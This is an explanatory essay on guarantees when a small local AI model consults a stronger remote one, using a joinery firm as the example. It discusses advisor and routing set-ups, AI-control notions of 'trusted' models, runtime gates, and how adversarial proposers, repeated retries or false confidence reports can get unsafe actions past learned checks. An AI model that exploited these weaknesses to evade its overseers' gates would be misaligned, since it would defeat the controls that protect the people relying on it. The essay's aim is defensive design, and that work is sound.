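# Safety guarantees when a weak local AI model takes advice from a strong remote one

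## How a small model and a stronger remote one share a task

Small language models can run on a laptop or an office workstation. The most capable ones run in data centres, and users reach them over a network and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. For much everyday work, the smaller models are no longer far behind. In *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, a May 2026 retrospective on two years of research into local AI, Saad-Falcon and Narayan put the openly downloadable models 6 to 12 months behind the frontier on most personal-assistant tasks, with the cloud still ahead in coding and browser-based work. This makes it attractive to have a small model do most of a task and call a much stronger one for the hard parts.

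The local model is the small one, which runs on hardware, or under rules, that its user controls. The remote model is the stronger one, which another party runs. Sharing a task between them saves money and may keep some data under the user's control. But the local model needs help with the parts it could not do alone, so it often struggles to tell good help from bad. The user would therefore like a guarantee, meaning a stated property that holds whenever a stated list of assumptions holds. The available guarantees depend heavily on how the two models divide the work.

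Suppose a joinery firm with nine employees uses an assistant that consists of a small model on a back-office workstation and ordinary software that carries out the model's commands. The assistant holds the firm's contracts, payroll, bank statements and seven years of mail. It can send mail from the firm's address and pay bills from the firm's account, and it maintains the script that produces the invoices. Most weeks, the small model can handle the work. Then the firm sells a staircase to a customer abroad and needs to know whether to charge value-added tax. A few days later, the invoice script starts applying discounts twice. The small model isn't reliable enough for either problem, so the assistant queries a stronger remote model.

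Bad help would hurt the firm differently in the two cases. An inspector may not find a wrong tax treatment until years later, while a bad edit to the script could put a stranger's bank account number on every invoice by the afternoon. The assistant also cannot take back any information it sends with its questions.

Small local models and stronger remote ones commonly share work in four ways. *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field along similar lines, by whether the models divide up requests, subtasks or single tokens. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts it by purpose (performance, cost, privacy, trustworthiness). For safety, it is more useful to ask what the remote model sees, which side acts, and which side makes the final decision.

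| Way of sharing | What the remote model sees | Which side acts | Which side has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to an executor | Usually the whole record of the task so far | Local | Local |
| Handing over the query | The query, and in a long session its history | Remote model writes the answer or command; local software carries it out | Remote, for that query |
| Splitting into subtasks | The task, and the partial results sent to it | Both, each on its own pieces | Whichever model assembles the pieces |
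| Mixing token by token | Usually all the text so far | Both, within one text | Depends on the rule that merges the tokens |

### Advice to an executor

Here the local model is the executor, which takes the actions, and the remote model is the adviser, which only gives guidance. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the adviser reads the task and the full record of the steps so far, then recommends next steps in ordinary language. It runs no tools, takes no actions and does not submit the final answer. The executor may follow the recommendation, adapt it or ignore it.

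A commercial version appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* announced a tool that pairs the company's large model Opus, as adviser, with one of its cheaper models, Sonnet or Haiku, as executor. Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, describes a consultation as follows.

1. In the middle of a task the executor emits a call to the adviser. The call has no content. The executor chooses the moment and nothing else.
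2. Anthropic's server starts a separate run of the adviser model and gives it the executor's full transcript: the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool definitions, all earlier turns and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn.
3. The adviser, which has no tools, writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens. The server discards the adviser's reasoning and returns only the advice.
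4. The executor carries on with the advice in its context. If the call fails, it receives an error code and carries on without.

Suppose the joinery firm used this tool. If the assistant had opened the payroll file earlier in the session, the adviser would receive the payroll along with the tax question, because the executor cannot trim the transcript. The firm might also be unable to read the reply. When the adviser is the newest Opus model, the customer's own software receives the advice only in encrypted form, and the server decrypts it for the executor. The firm could then see what its assistant did after a consultation but not what the adviser had recommended. An older adviser, Opus 4.8, returns plain text.

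The gains can be large. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus adviser, with one attempt at each of 1,266 problems. The advised Haiku still scored 29% below Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less per task. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repair problems in nine languages, Sonnet with an Opus adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less. This result is harder to interpret because Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, while the advised Sonnet had thinking switched off and a special prompt for coding. All of these runs used a capable adviser that was trying to help, so they provide no evidence about how Haiku would respond to bad advice.

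A more basic reservation is that Anthropic runs both the adviser and the executor, which is also an Anthropic model, on its own servers. The tool therefore divides labour between a weak model and a strong one while a single company controls both. The pattern does not require a single operator. LiteLLM's *anthropic advisor tool* describes a software layer that runs the same loop for models from other providers, and a firm could write a similar loop around a model in its own office. Each consultation would then disclose material that had previously stayed in the building.

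The executor formally has the final say, but in practice its instructions affect how it uses the advice. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* includes a suggested prompt for coding tasks that instructs the executor to give the advice "serious weight" and depart from it when a step fails in practice or when a primary source contradicts a specific claim. The prompt also includes the line "A passing self-test is not evidence the advice is wrong". This is sensible guidance for software, where steps do fail visibly. It helps much less in the staircase example, because charging the wrong tax causes no visible failure, and unless the executor has the relevant rule to hand, it has no primary source to check the advice against. An executor in that position will nearly always follow the advice.

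### Handing over the whole query

A simpler arrangement hands the hard question to the remote model outright. Routing chooses a model before either has tried to answer. In a cascade, the local model tries first, and the query goes to the remote model only if the result seems inadequate. That judgment can come from the user. In *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026), a programmer's rejection of the small model's suggestion helps determine whether to use the larger one, which then receives the rejected text as a clue.

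Routing queries between local and cloud models saves resources because most queries are easy. Saad-Falcon and Narayan report that 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries could be answered correctly by at least one of more than twenty local models, and that routing cut energy, compute and cost by 60 to 80% compared with a cloud-only baseline. The 88.7% figure slightly overstates what the firm could expect from one local model, since the best single model answered 71.3% correctly.

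For a single question, the local side decides only whether to ask the remote model, which then sees the question and writes the answer. In a longer session, the models may switch partway through. *Large Language Models over Networks* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this requires sending the earlier dialogue to the new model and processing it again. The overhead of switching therefore grows with the conversation, and a system that chooses a model at each turn to minimise overhead tends to stay with the one it is already using. If a session at the joinery firm went to the remote model for the invoice script, a later question about an employee's sick pay might go there too.

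When a task is a long chain of actions, the local system can also hand over single steps. In *EdgeWise* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a local model with nine billion parameters works through a task in a command line and can pass any step to a cloud model. This differs from advice because the cloud model writes the command for a delegated step itself, and the local system runs it before the small model resumes.

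With GPT-5.5 as the cloud model, the pair solved 71.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line problems, for a total of $57. GPT-5.5 alone solved 74.2% for $90. On SWE-ReBench, a set of software repairs, the pair did slightly better than GPT-5.5 alone (58.2% against 56.4%) at about half the cost. These costs exclude local computation. The system also worked with the small model running locally on a desktop machine, an NVIDIA DGX Spark.

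Which steps a local model delegates to the cloud matters more for safety than how many. The trained model delegated an average of 5.8 steps per task on Terminal-Bench, and 43% of those steps wrote or edited files. Training had favored delegating such steps because an earlier analysis of 2,400 runs had found that success correlated more with cloud involvement in writing and editing than with cloud involvement in anything else. The correlation was modest (0.20, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30), but its direction is what one would expect, since writing a fix is harder than reading a directory. Unlike reading, writing also changes the system, so a local model may perform most of the steps in a task while the remote model writes many of those with lasting effects, such as the new line in the firm's invoice script.

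Shi and colleagues also varied how much history the cloud model received with each step. The full history gave the best results and cost the most. Nearly the full history, with the local model's reasoning left out, gave the second-best results. Shorter extracts did worse, so a firm that wants to send less can expect somewhat poorer help.

### Splitting the task into pieces

Both arrangements described so far tend to send everything to the remote model. One alternative is to keep the bulky material on the local device and have the two models work on different parts of the task. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) presents two protocols for answering questions about long documents.

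In the simpler protocol, Minion, the local model has the document and the remote model has only the question. The two chat until the remote model gives a final answer. *Minions*, a plain-language account of the same work by Eyuboglu, Biderman and Narayan, compares this to a junior analyst consulting a senior expert. The remote model asked for too much at once. Small models did badly with instructions in several parts (splitting them into separate requests improved results by 56 points in one test), and they lost accuracy as documents got longer.

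The second protocol, Minions, addresses both weaknesses by working in rounds. The remote model first writes a short Python function without seeing the document. On the user's device, this function cuts the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with a simple instruction, for instance to extract total revenue for 2015. The local model runs these jobs in parallel, and for each one it either abstains or returns an answer with an explanation and a citation. The device drops the abstentions and sends the rest to the remote model, which gives a final answer or begins another round.

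Narayan and colleagues tested both protocols on financial reports (FinanceBench), patient records (LongHealth) and scientific papers (QASPER). The local model was an eight-billion-parameter Llama, and the remote model was GPT-4o.

| System | Average accuracy | Cloud cost per query | FinanceBench | LongHealth | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 0.444 | $0 | 0.326 | 0.468 | 0.538 |
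| Minion | 0.630 | $0.008 | 0.804 | 0.635 | 0.450 |
| Minions | 0.709 | $0.042 | 0.804 | 0.740 | 0.582 |
| Remote model alone | 0.724 | $0.233 | 0.826 | 0.748 | 0.598 |

Minion recovers 87% of the remote model's performance at 30.4 times lower cost, and Minions recovers 97.9% at 5.7 times lower cost. These percentages are each system's score divided by the remote model's score, and the local model alone already gets 61%. Minion therefore closes about two thirds of the gap between the local and remote models, and Minions about 95%. On scientific papers (last column), however, Minion scored 0.450, below the 0.538 that the local model scored alone. A stronger model with the final say can make the result worse if it works from a poor summary.

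Narayan and colleagues state that they do not address privacy in Minions, although the document never leaves the device whole. If the firm uses Minions to find every past sale abroad in seven years of mail, the local model sends the remote one whichever extracts from customers' letters it judges relevant. A program written by the remote model also runs on the firm's own workstation, with the entire mailbox as its input. Unless the firm confines that program, the remote side gains more access than a pasted document would have given it. The remote model also assembles the answer, so it has final control over what the answer says.

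By the 2026 retrospective, Narayan, now working with Saad-Falcon, had moved the remote model further from the live task. (The retrospective repeats the figures for Minions unchanged but gives a higher one for Minion, 87.9%.) Saad-Falcon and Narayan sum up the newer approach as "Cloud at search time, local at inference time". A frontier model reads logs of the local assistant's work and proposes changes to its set-up, a test on held-out tasks filters out changes that make it worse, and the resulting assistant then runs without the cloud. *OpenJarvis* (2026) reports that local systems tuned this way came within 3.2 percentage points of the best cloud system on average over eight benchmarks, at roughly one 800th of the marginal cost in fees. The joinery firm would no longer send out each tax question as it arose, but it would still have shown the logs to an outsider and would be relying on changes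 that the outsider designed.

The small model can also divide up the task. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to call GPT-5 and other models as tools and to combine their outputs. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5. The small model makes the final decision in this setup, but the training mattered. An off-the-shelf model of the same size that was only prompted to coordinate relied heavily on GPT-5, so a small model can be the coordinator and still leave most of the decisions to other models.

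### Mixing token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, so the finest way to divide a task is for two models to share the choice of tokens within a sentence. In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), a lightweight router learns which of several specialised models should produce each next token. Li and colleagues describe versions in which the local model writes the easy tokens and passes the harder ones to the cloud. Models also share the choice in speculative decoding, where one drafts tokens and a second accepts or rejects them.

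A model normally needs to see the text so far to continue it, so the remote model will usually see the prompt and any files in it. Many methods of this type require more access to the remote model than customers can get. Yuan and colleagues note that speculative decoding and related methods require access to the models' internals and close coordination between the machines, while many commercial models only accept and return text.

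The share of tokens each model writes is a poor measure of its influence on the answer. In the answer to the staircase question, nearly every word is routine, and the conclusion depends on one word, "exempt" or "taxable". A system that calls the strong model only where the two models' reasoning would diverge may call it for that word alone. The strong model would then determine the conclusion, even though the local model wrote almost all of the answer.

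### Four meanings of "trusted"

"Trusted" has at least four meanings when a firm says it trusts its local model and distrusts the remote one. A model can be trusted in any one of these senses without being trusted in the others.

In research on AI control, which studies how to get useful work from models that may be working against their developers, a "trusted" model is typically one that is too weak to pursue a hidden plan. The firm's owner is more likely to mean that the firm controls the model, because it chooses the version, keeps the logs and can switch the model off. Her accountant would mean that the model is reliable, in that its answers on tax are usually right. In computer security, a trusted component is one whose failure would break the guarantee, whether or not it is reliable. An untrusted component can behave in any way without breaking the guarantee.

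The firm controls its local model, which is weak and unreliable on tax. Even a weak model can do harm. A forged letter announcing a supplier's "new bank details" could lead it to pay a thief, even if the model has no hidden plan. The remote model may be very reliable on tax, but the firm does not control it, and it is far too capable for anyone to argue that it could not pursue a plan of its own. Haiku, as the executor in Anthropic's tool, is comparatively weak, but the firm does not control it either. If the firm instead bought a large server and downloaded the strongest open model it could find, it would control a model that is not weak.

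In the security sense, whether a model is trusted depends on the system around it and the guarantee in question. Suppose the firm wants to be sure that no money goes to a payee outside an approved list. It installs a gate, a check that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect. Here the gate is a short program between the assistant and the bank that compares account numbers with the list. For this guarantee, the program and the list are trusted, and both models are untrusted, because money would still go only to approved payees if either model went completely wrong. If the firm removes the program, the local model becomes trusted, although the model itself hasn't changed. If the assistant also runs payment commands written by the remote model, as with a delegated step in EdgeWise, the remote model becomes trusted too, even though it is neither weak nor under the firm's control.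 The same thing happens less visibly if the firm keeps the gate but lets the assistant edit the list.

None of this protects the payroll from disclosure or makes the tax treatment correct. Those guarantees depend on different trusted components, so the firm has to ask who or what it must trust for each guarantee in each arrangement. With an adviser, payments depend on the local model or on a gate, while the secrecy of the payroll depends on the remote provider once a consultation includes it. With Minions, the secrecy of the mailbox also depends on a program that the remote model wrote and on a small model's choice of extracts. In all four arrangements, the tax answer depends on the remote model unless someone on the local side can check it.

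## Guarantees that hold however bad the advice is

A guarantee consists of a property, the assumptions under which it holds, and the trusted components those assumptions describe. The joinery firm's guarantee about approved payees depends on the gate, the list, and the bank, which must act only on instructions that come through the gate. None of these assumptions concerns the remote model, so the guarantee holds however bad its advice is.

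The claim that the assistant will not pay a stranger could rest on a proof, a probability bound or a test result. A proof covers every possible input as long as its assumptions hold. A probability bound allows failures at a stated rate, and it usually assumes that future cases resemble the sample used to calculate it. A forger who words his letters to get past a filter breaks that assumption. A test result covers only the cases somebody tried. If the firm watches 50 payments and all go to the right place, it can rule out an error rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, provided the next payments are like those 50. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want engineers to keep these kinds of evidence separate. They note that a threshold derived from testing does not become a formal guarantee when somebody builds it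 into a safety monitor.

A safety property holds when nothing forbidden happens, such as a payment to a stranger. A quality property holds when the result is good, such as a correct tax answer. Software can often enforce a safety property by refusing to act, but refusing can't produce a correct tax answer. Either sort of property can have any of the three kinds of support. For example, some quality properties have been proved, while some safety claims are supported only by a few tests.

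### The Simplex architecture

Engineers have had to build safe aircraft and medical devices that contain parts nobody can verify. A surgical patient with a morphine pump presses the button when the pain is bad, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives this example and a simpler one from computing. A programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is known to be correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or change any. A short routine then checks in one pass whether the output is in order. If the output is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The final list is always correctly sorted, even if a saboteur wrote the fast program, and the user loses at most some time.

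Most advice can't be checked this easily. For example, there is no quick way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha argues that a command can be safe to execute even when nobody can tell whether it is correct, as long as it leaves the system in a state from which a simpler controller can recover. Similarly, a weak local model may be unable to judge a piece of advice but still be able to tell whether it could recover from following it.

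The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, builds on this idea. An untrusted high-performance controller normally runs the system, while a simple safe controller that engineers can verify stands by. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the safe controller before the system leaves the range of states that controller can handle. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, using control laws from the older 747, can handle. Engineers had known those laws for over 25 years.

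The hard part is deciding where to switch to the safe controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two systems in which a neural network was the untrusted controller. For a balancing pendulum, they could calculate a region from which the safe controller would always bring the pole back upright. For a small rover, no set of equations covered everything it might meet, so they used limits on speed and distance from obstacles, of the kind an engineer would choose. An office assistant is much more like the rover, because equations can't cover everything it might meet either.

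Checking that the next state is safe is not enough. A car one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything, but if it is moving fast, it can no longer stop in time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by always keeping a complete safe plan in reserve.

1. The high-performance controller proposes one command.
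2. A second controller extends it into a plan that starts with the proposed command and ends somewhere the system can stay safe forever, such as parked at the side of the road.
3. The decision module checks the whole plan by simulating it. If the plan passes, it replaces the plan in reserve.
4. The system executes the first command of whichever plan is now in reserve.

If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system continues with the old plan. The system starts with a safe plan, and the decision module only replaces one safe plan with another, so by induction there is a safe plan at every step, whatever either controller proposes. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft across a circle. The networks caused a collision when they flew without the decision module, but with it, 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

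Neither controller is trusted here, not even the one that writes the safe plan. A strong remote model could therefore propose both an action and the safe plan to fall back on, and the local side would only have to check the plan. That check relies on simulation, so the local side still needs an accurate model of how the world responds.

Mehmood and colleagues also point out that safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a decision module that rejects every proposal is safe. They therefore prove a second theorem, about usefulness. The high-performance controller stays in control throughout if every proposal leaves a way out and the planner and the decision module always recognise it.

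Sha lists three things to verify in any such design: that faults in the untrusted part cannot corrupt the trusted part, that the trusted part runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. For the firm, this means the assistant must not be able to edit the gate. These requirements are also a reason not to use a second copy of the local model as the gate. In digital control systems for nuclear plants, according to *GURU* (2026), the main worry about common failures is a software fault that every identical copy shares, and the established defence is to use different designs.

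### Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance

*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to AI models that draft several actions at once, using a method called Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance. Its main tests come from energy management and include scheduling the charging of a household battery and deciding which power stations to run over 48 time steps, a task known as unit commitment. A conventional solver handles both tasks well but can be slow, so the AI is used to reduce the solver's running time.

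1. An untrusted proposer drafts the next few actions (four in most of the battery tests).
2. A trusted check simulates them one at a time and stops at the first that would break a hard constraint, such as the capacity of the battery.
3. From the actions that remain, a value test selects the longest opening stretch, or prefix, that is not too expensive.
4. The system executes that prefix. If no prefix passes, it calls the solver for a single action, checks that action as well, and executes it.

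The value test relies on an estimate V of the cost still to come from any given state. A prefix passes if

cost of the prefix + V(state where it ends) ≤ V(state where it starts) + τ × |V(state where it starts)|

where τ is a tolerance that the operator sets. Suppose the estimated remaining cost is 100 and τ is 0.04. A four-step prefix that costs 30 and leaves an estimated 73 to pay comes to 103, which is within the limit of 104. If it left 76 to pay, the system would try the first three steps instead.

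Safety does not depend on the proposer, because the system executes only actions that have passed the feasibility check. When the check rejects the first action of a draft, the solver supplies another, and the argument assumes that the solver always has a permissible one. Safety does not depend on V either, so a badly wrong cost estimate can waste money but cannot break a constraint.

Zhou and colleagues argue against letting one learned model judge both cost and safety. If a battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours and a learned model estimates its future charge to within 0.2, an action that would bring the charge to 10.1 might get an estimate of 9.9 and pass. An exact calculation would always reject it. Rejecting any estimate above 9.8 would solve this if the error really never exceeded 0.2. But error figures for learned models usually come from samples, and an untrusted proposer may steer towards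 the cases where the estimate is worst.

The value test gives a weaker kind of guarantee. By the rule above, each accepted prefix costs at most the drop in V plus the tolerance. Adding these bounds over an episode cancels the intermediate values, because each prefix ends where the next stretch begins. The total cost is therefore at most the cost of using the solver at every step, plus the tolerances and any slack in the solver's own steps. If V can be wrong by up to ε, each accepted prefix adds at most (2 + τ)ε to this bound, with ε from the error at each end and τε from the tolerance.

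Zhou and colleagues tested the method with open language models and with adversaries that knew exactly how the check worked.

| Proposer and task | Runs with a violation, without the gate | Runs with a violation, behind the gate | Solver calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, battery | 98% | 0 | 66.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, battery | 100% | 0 | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, battery | 0 | 0 | 65.5% |
| Adversary seeking violations, battery | 100% | 0 | 0 |
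| Adversary seeking violations, power stations | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model broke constraints in nearly every direct run but in none behind the gate. Its gated schedules cost on average 3.2% more than the solver's. The gate rejected everything the adversary proposed and the solver produced every schedule, so the adversary could only remove the speedup. The proof already implies that no violations will get through the gate, so their absence mainly shows that the code does what the proof assumes.

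The largest time savings came from the power stations, where the solver is slow. With Qwen3-8B as the proposer, runs were on average 2.96 times faster than using the solver at every step, though a few very large gains raise that average. Total computing time fell by a factor of 2.02. Runs cost 2.1% more on average than the solver's, and the most expensive cost 15.5% more. A simple rule that proposes leaving the power stations unchanged achieved a factor of 1.79 alone, so most of the saving came from the method rather than the language model.

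One test added random errors to the feasibility check, of up to 20% of the range of possible states. The check still let no unsafe action through, but the share of solver calls saved fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. This result is encouraging for the battery problem, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Zhou and colleagues' own argument implies that an inexact check can let an unsafe action through, and random errors are less dangerous than errors an attacker searches for.

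Zhou and colleagues' safety guarantees hold whatever the proposer, but their claim that the same is true of their cost guarantees is too strong. Their probability bound on the extra cost assumes that the states the system meets in use resemble those in the calibration sample, and the proposer influences which states the system meets. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that calibration on one system's ordinary behaviour does not by itself cover every possible proposer. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests on power stations, an adversary that tried to run up costs without limit pushed every accepted prefix outside the nominal cost budget, but it broke no constraint.

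Zhou and colleagues' trusted solver is good at its task, whereas the joinery firm's trusted model is the weak one. Without the gate, every language model's battery schedules cost at least a third more than the solver's. Behind the gate, a network trained for the battery task beat the solver on 15 of 18 days from a season it had not seen in training, but the cost bound guarantees only that results will not be much worse than the solver's. A similar guarantee would be of little use to the firm, because it would ensure only that the tax answer was not much worse than the small model's own.

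### Repeated attempts and incomplete information

Suppose the firm installs a small classifier to block unacceptable outgoing letters, and it wrongly passes 5% of them. Each time it blocks a letter, the assistant asks the remote model for another version. If the classifier's errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of n unacceptable versions is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 versions and 92% for 50. Wan and colleagues use the same figures to show that a 5% error rate per proposal can produce a higher error rate for the system. This can happen without malice, because people normally retry after a rejection when they use these models. If the errors are related, the chance for 10 versions could be anywhere from 5%, if the classifier makes the same mistake on every version, to 50%.

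The remedy is to fix the set of allowed actions before looking at any proposals, and to limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that this probability equals the highest chance of an unsafe action that any proposer can cause in a single step, even if the proposer sees the whole set before choosing from it. Certificate-Gated Prefix Acceptance can tolerate unlimited retries because it runs an exact check on a fully known state, so there is no error rate for repeated attempts to increase.

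The guarantee fails if there is a second route to the bank that avoids the gate. It also fails if a rule waives the check when the proposer reports high confidence, because a hostile proposer will always claim high confidence.

Even a perfect check can only use the information it has. Suppose a supplier's letter announces a new bank account, and the letter may be genuine or forged. Wan and colleagues prove that any gate must satisfy

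α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance of accepting a forged change, β is the chance of refusing a genuine one, and δ measures how well the available evidence separates the two cases (0 if it looks the same in both, 1 if it always tells them apart). If the forgery is perfect, δ is 0, and a gate that accepts 90% of genuine changes must also accept at least 90% of forged ones. If small discrepancies in the letter raise δ to 0.3, the gate must still accept at least 60% of the forgeries. A more capable model behind the gate cannot improve on this bound. A phone call to the number the firm already has on file can, because it brings in new evidence. The firm can also avoid the choice by holding the payment until somebody has made that call, which is acceptable whether or not the letter is genuine.

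### A ceiling on the cost of bad advice

A gate is of little use when every option is permissible and the advice only affects cost. Suppose the firm can rent or buy a spray booth for lacquering staircases, but does not know how long the orders will last. Buying too early may waste the purchase price, and renting for too long wastes the rent. Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem. In the usual version, a skier who does not know how many days the season will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100.

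*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that use unreliable predictions but still have proven guarantees on their results. Two numbers describe such a method, both based on the ratio of its loss to the loss of the best decision in hindsight. Consistency is the worst ratio when the prediction is exactly right, and robustness is the worst ratio over all predictions, however wrong.

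The skier could follow the forecast, buying at once if it predicts a season of 100 days or more and otherwise renting throughout. This is the best decision if the forecast is right. But if the forecast wrongly predicts a short season, the skier may keep renting indefinitely, and there is no limit to the ratio between their cost and that of the best decision. The skier could also ignore the forecast and buy on day 100, which never costs more than 1.99 times as much as the best decision.

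A compromise uses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller value means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is for at least 100 days, the skier buys at the start of day 100 × λ, and otherwise at the start of day 100 / λ. With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 in the first case and day 200 in the second.

If the forecast of a long season is right, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, for a total of 149. Buying at once would have cost 100, so the ratio is 1.49. If the season instead ends on day 50, the skier has spent 149 when renting throughout would have cost 50, a ratio of 2.98. If the forecast wrongly predicts a short season, the skier rents for 199 days and then buys, spending 299 instead of 100, a ratio of 2.99. The method is therefore about 1.5-consistent and 3-robust.

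| Rule | Worst ratio if the forecast is right | Worst ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | 1 | No limit |
| λ = 0.1 (buy on day 10 or day 1,000) | 1.09 | 10.99 |
| λ = 0.5 (buy on day 50 or day 200) | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| Ignore the forecast (buy on day 100) | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019) prove in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* that, for fixed rules, it is almost impossible to improve both numbers at once by using the advice better. Consider a rule that keeps the ratio at or below 1.49 when the advice is right. If it gets correct advice about a season of 150 days, where the best possible cost is 100, it can spend at most 149, so it must buy on day 50 or earlier. If it gets the same advice in a season that ends on the day it buys, its inputs up to that day are the same, so it still buys then and pays at least 2.98 times the best cost.

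The argument works for advice of any length, so a single bit indicating whether the season will last at least 100 days is as useful here as a long report with reasons. Angelopoulos and colleagues reach the 2.98 exactly by changing the rule to buy on day 100 instead of day 200 when a short season is forecast.

Choosing the purchase day at random helps. Wei and Zhang (2020) analyse this approach in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*. For the same price and trust parameter, their formulas give average ratios of about 1.27 when the advice is right and 2.58 at worst. The worst-case ratio holds only if whoever supplies the bad advice does not know which day was drawn.

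The firm could use a language model as the forecaster. It would ask for a number of days, read one number from the reply, and treat anything unreadable as a forecast of zero. The worst-case bound would still apply, since it holds for any number. The firm would lose this guarantee if it also let the model set λ by reporting its confidence. The firm must choose λ before it knows the forecast's error, so a false report of confidence could raise the bound without limit.

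Most advice cannot be reduced to a number in this way. Zhao and colleagues find no general result that extends such guarantees to free-form text, and they stress that each new use needs its own model and proof. Ski rental also has a decent rule for acting without any advice, which costs at most 1.99 times the best possible amount. The firm knows of no comparable rule for its tax question, and it cannot tell in advance how expensive a wrong answer could become.

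### What the joinery firm can and cannot guarantee

A payment limit is among the easiest guarantees to enforce. Suppose the assistant may pay out at most €5,000 in any seven days. The gate adds each proposed payment to those of the past week and rejects it if the total exceeds €5,000. Because the limit is exact and the gate can check it with a few lines of arithmetic, the guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the advice.

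A limit of €1,000 on each payment would not stop twenty payments of €999, so the gate has to check the running total, including payments that the bank has not yet processed. If two requests arrive together, it must finish handling one before it checks the other. The guarantee covers only the weekly total, so an assistant that wasted the full €5,000 every week would lose the firm €260,000 a year without breaking the limit.

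The gate may also permit an action that causes trouble later. If the assistant spends the whole €5,000 on oak on Monday, it cannot pay the electricity bill on Thursday. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds a similar gap in driving systems, where most safety filters check for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its own filter also checks whether a command leaves the rest of the journey possible. The firm's gate could similarly reserve money for known upcoming bills.

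Nobody can write an exact check for "Do not mislead the client", because a letter can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. A model could judge each letter, but its judgement would be a learned estimate with an error rate, so with repeated attempts a misleading letter will eventually be approved. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which places a gate in front of changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems, has the same limitation. The gate enforces the approval procedure exactly, but the judgement about what a change means remains probabilistic. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting methods such as Simplex to language-model agents as an open question, partly because these agents fail through reasoning errors that no explicit rule covers.

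The firm can replace the property with narrower ones that software can check. Every price in a letter must match the price list, and every delivery date must match the workshop calendar. These are real guarantees and probably worth having, but they don't rule out misleading letters, and the firm should not tell its clients that its software does.

The remaining assumption is that a safe fallback exists. For payments it usually does, since the assistant can decline to pay and leave the matter to the owner. For the invoice script, the assistant can stop sending invoices, which is fine for a few days but harmful after a month. For the staircase, there may be no fallback. Once the firm has delivered it and the deadline for the invoice arrives, the firm must send the invoice with or without the tax. Sending nothing is also a breach, so the firm would be in the wrong even if a gate rejected every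 proposal.

Asking the accountant is a fallback only if she answers before the deadline, because Sha requires the trusted part to run in time. The firm would do better to follow the Black-Box Simplex rule of never entering a situation without a way out. Before it signs the contract, the firm can still wait, decline the order, or agree a price that allows for either tax treatment. The gate can enforce this rule exactly by blocking the assistant from confirming a sale abroad until the accountant has approved the tax treatment.

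## Answers a weak model can check exactly

A gate can block a forbidden payment, but it can't correct a wrong answer. For some tasks, the firm can also get a guarantee that the answer itself is correct. Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, so an ordinary program on the firm's workstation can confirm answers that the local model could not have produced.

### Certificates

Suppose the firm has to cut 31 rails and balusters of different lengths from 4-metre oak battens, using as few battens as possible. There are about 10²⁸ ways to distribute 31 pieces over eight battens. Good software doesn't try them all, but the search can still be slow. The remote model returns a plan that uses eight battens. To check it, a program confirms that every piece appears once and that the pieces on each batten, with an allowance for the saw cuts, add up to no more than 4 metres. That takes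 a few dozen additions.

A certificate is extra material sent with an answer that lets a weaker party check it. Here the answer is that eight battens are enough, and the plan is the certificate. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the standard theoretical model, in which finding the certificate may take exponential time but checking it takes only polynomial time. The checker reads the certificate without asking any questions.

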